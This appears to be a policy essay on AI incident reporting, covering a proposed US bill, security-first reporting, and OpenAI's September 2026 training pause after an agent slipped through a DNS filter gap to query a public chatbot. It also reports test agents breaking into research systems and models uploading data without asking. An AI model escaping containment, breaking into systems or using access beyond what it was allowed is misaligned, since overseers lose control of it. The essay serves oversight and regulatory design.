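Members of the US House of Representatives introduced H.R. 9333 in June 2026. According to McGregor, the bill would define terms such as vulnerability, hazard, misuse and adverse event, begin with voluntary measures and create a path to federal incident reporting. Common definitions would make databases easier to compare even before reporting became compulsory. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

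McGregor recommends that governments start by collecting reports of AI security incidents. They already have decades of experience with security flaws, for example through the CVE system, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability a standard number. Companies and governments generally agree that sharing this information helps everyone. Collecting evidence of harm is much more contentious, because victims can use it in court. The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its power to collect reports of dangerous products and still faces challenges to it.

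A government that followed this advice would learn about agents that break into servers or hackers who steal a model. It would miss most of the harms that AIID and AIM record, such as wrongful arrests, biased credit scores and chatbots that encourage self-harm. Even fraud with a cloned voice might not count, because the fraudster may not break into any computer system. Starting this way would be politically easier, but it would probably leave out many of the people who are least able to make their case public.

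Recording only security incidents could also do more harm if officials forgot what the data left out. A ministry with detailed monthly figures on security and none on benefit decisions might conclude that security was the bigger problem. McGregor therefore wants governments to label the records as AI *security* incident data, and to expand to other harms once they have the staff and systems to handle them. When they expand, they should also keep the original security category, so that the first year of wider reporting doesn't look like a sudden rise in AI harm.

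McGregor and Kathrin Grosse have warned elsewhere that methods from one field may work badly in the other. For example, security teams often keep a flaw secret until someone has fixed it. That protects users from attackers, but the same delay would be harmful if a chatbot were giving dangerous medical advice and users could protect themselves by ignoring it.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

In September 2026, OpenAI acted on a precursor before anyone had reported serious harm from it. The company was already on alert after agents in an internal test broke into its research systems and those of Hugging Face in July, an incident OpenAI later called a "warning shot". In August, it announced that it had stopped some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run.

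On 20 September, an agent was practising web searches on an offline copy of the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filter for the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. The agent used this gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains the safeguards that followed. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and that OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch had failed. Most of the delay therefore came after the alarm had reached someone,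 much as in conflict warning.

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It said it would resume once it had confirmed the repair and tested the system again with simulated attacks. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI also added blocks to two independent layers of its network and built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but people first need time to decide whether to give that order. OpenAI's decision to stop a job automatically when monitoring detects internet access could therefore matter more than the control system, if the automatic stop works.

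Several things made this response easier than a government's response to a war. OpenAI had written down its assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The incident disproved the first assumption, so staff did not have to argue about whether a vague risk had increased. The people who received the alarm worked for the company that could stop the run. OpenAI could also check that the gap was real and that the repair worked, whereas nobody can rerun a country's history without mediators. Still, finding a real gap does not show that serious harm would have followed without the pause.

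The July break-in probably also contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause training. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI made after July were not enough. A company without that experience might have repaired the filter and continued training.

OpenAI also had earlier signs that its models might use the internet in unintended ways. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models uploaded data to public file-hosting sites in October and January without asking the user. OpenAI disclosed these cases in mid-September, too late for outsiders to treat them as warnings of the July break-in. Under its new policy, OpenAI aims to disclose cases within six business days if they are ready and within 12 if they need a minor investigation, with no fixed limit for complex cases.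 The policy is voluntary, and OpenAI's Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common disclosure standard.

### What a public body would need

A public body could not have responded to the September escape in the same way under current reporting laws. It might never have received a report, because nobody was hurt. California's category for deceptive models comes closest to covering the event, but lawyers could argue about whether slipping through a faulty filter counts as deception, or whether asking a chatbot questions shows a higher catastrophic risk. Even if the event had qualified, a developer that discovered it on 20 September would have had until 5 October to report it, four days after the pause ended.

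The reporting rule would therefore have to cover broken safeguards as well as injuries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. A regulator could require them to file the main assumptions behind their safety argument and report within a day if one turned out to be false. This requirement would have covered the September escape. Developers might respond by writing assumptions that are too vague to disprove, so the regulator would have to reject statements such as "the model has limited internet access" and ask exactly which connections the model can make.

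The regulator would also need people who can read the logs and test the repair, or it would have to take the company's word for both. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions that evaluate models before release. Those evaluations would not have covered this incident, because it happened during training. California's law also does not give the state's emergency office the power to stop a training run.

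A public body could make other developers check for the same gap, which OpenAI could not do alone. A warning that left out the company's name and network details might be enough. It would resemble a security alert, so McGregor's proposal could work well here despite its narrow coverage.

A regulator with the power to order a pause would have to allow for false alarms. If one such escape in 20 would lead to serious harm, and each caused an eleven-day pause, developers would lose about 220 days of training for each serious case they might prevent. That could be worthwhile if the harm were grave enough, but companies would have a strong reason not to report escapes. The regulator could reduce this loss by acting in the same order as OpenAI, stopping the affected run at once and extending the pause to other models only if they relied on the same safeguard. It would also need to announce beforehand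 what evidence would end the pause, so that a company could start repairs without first negotiating the terms.
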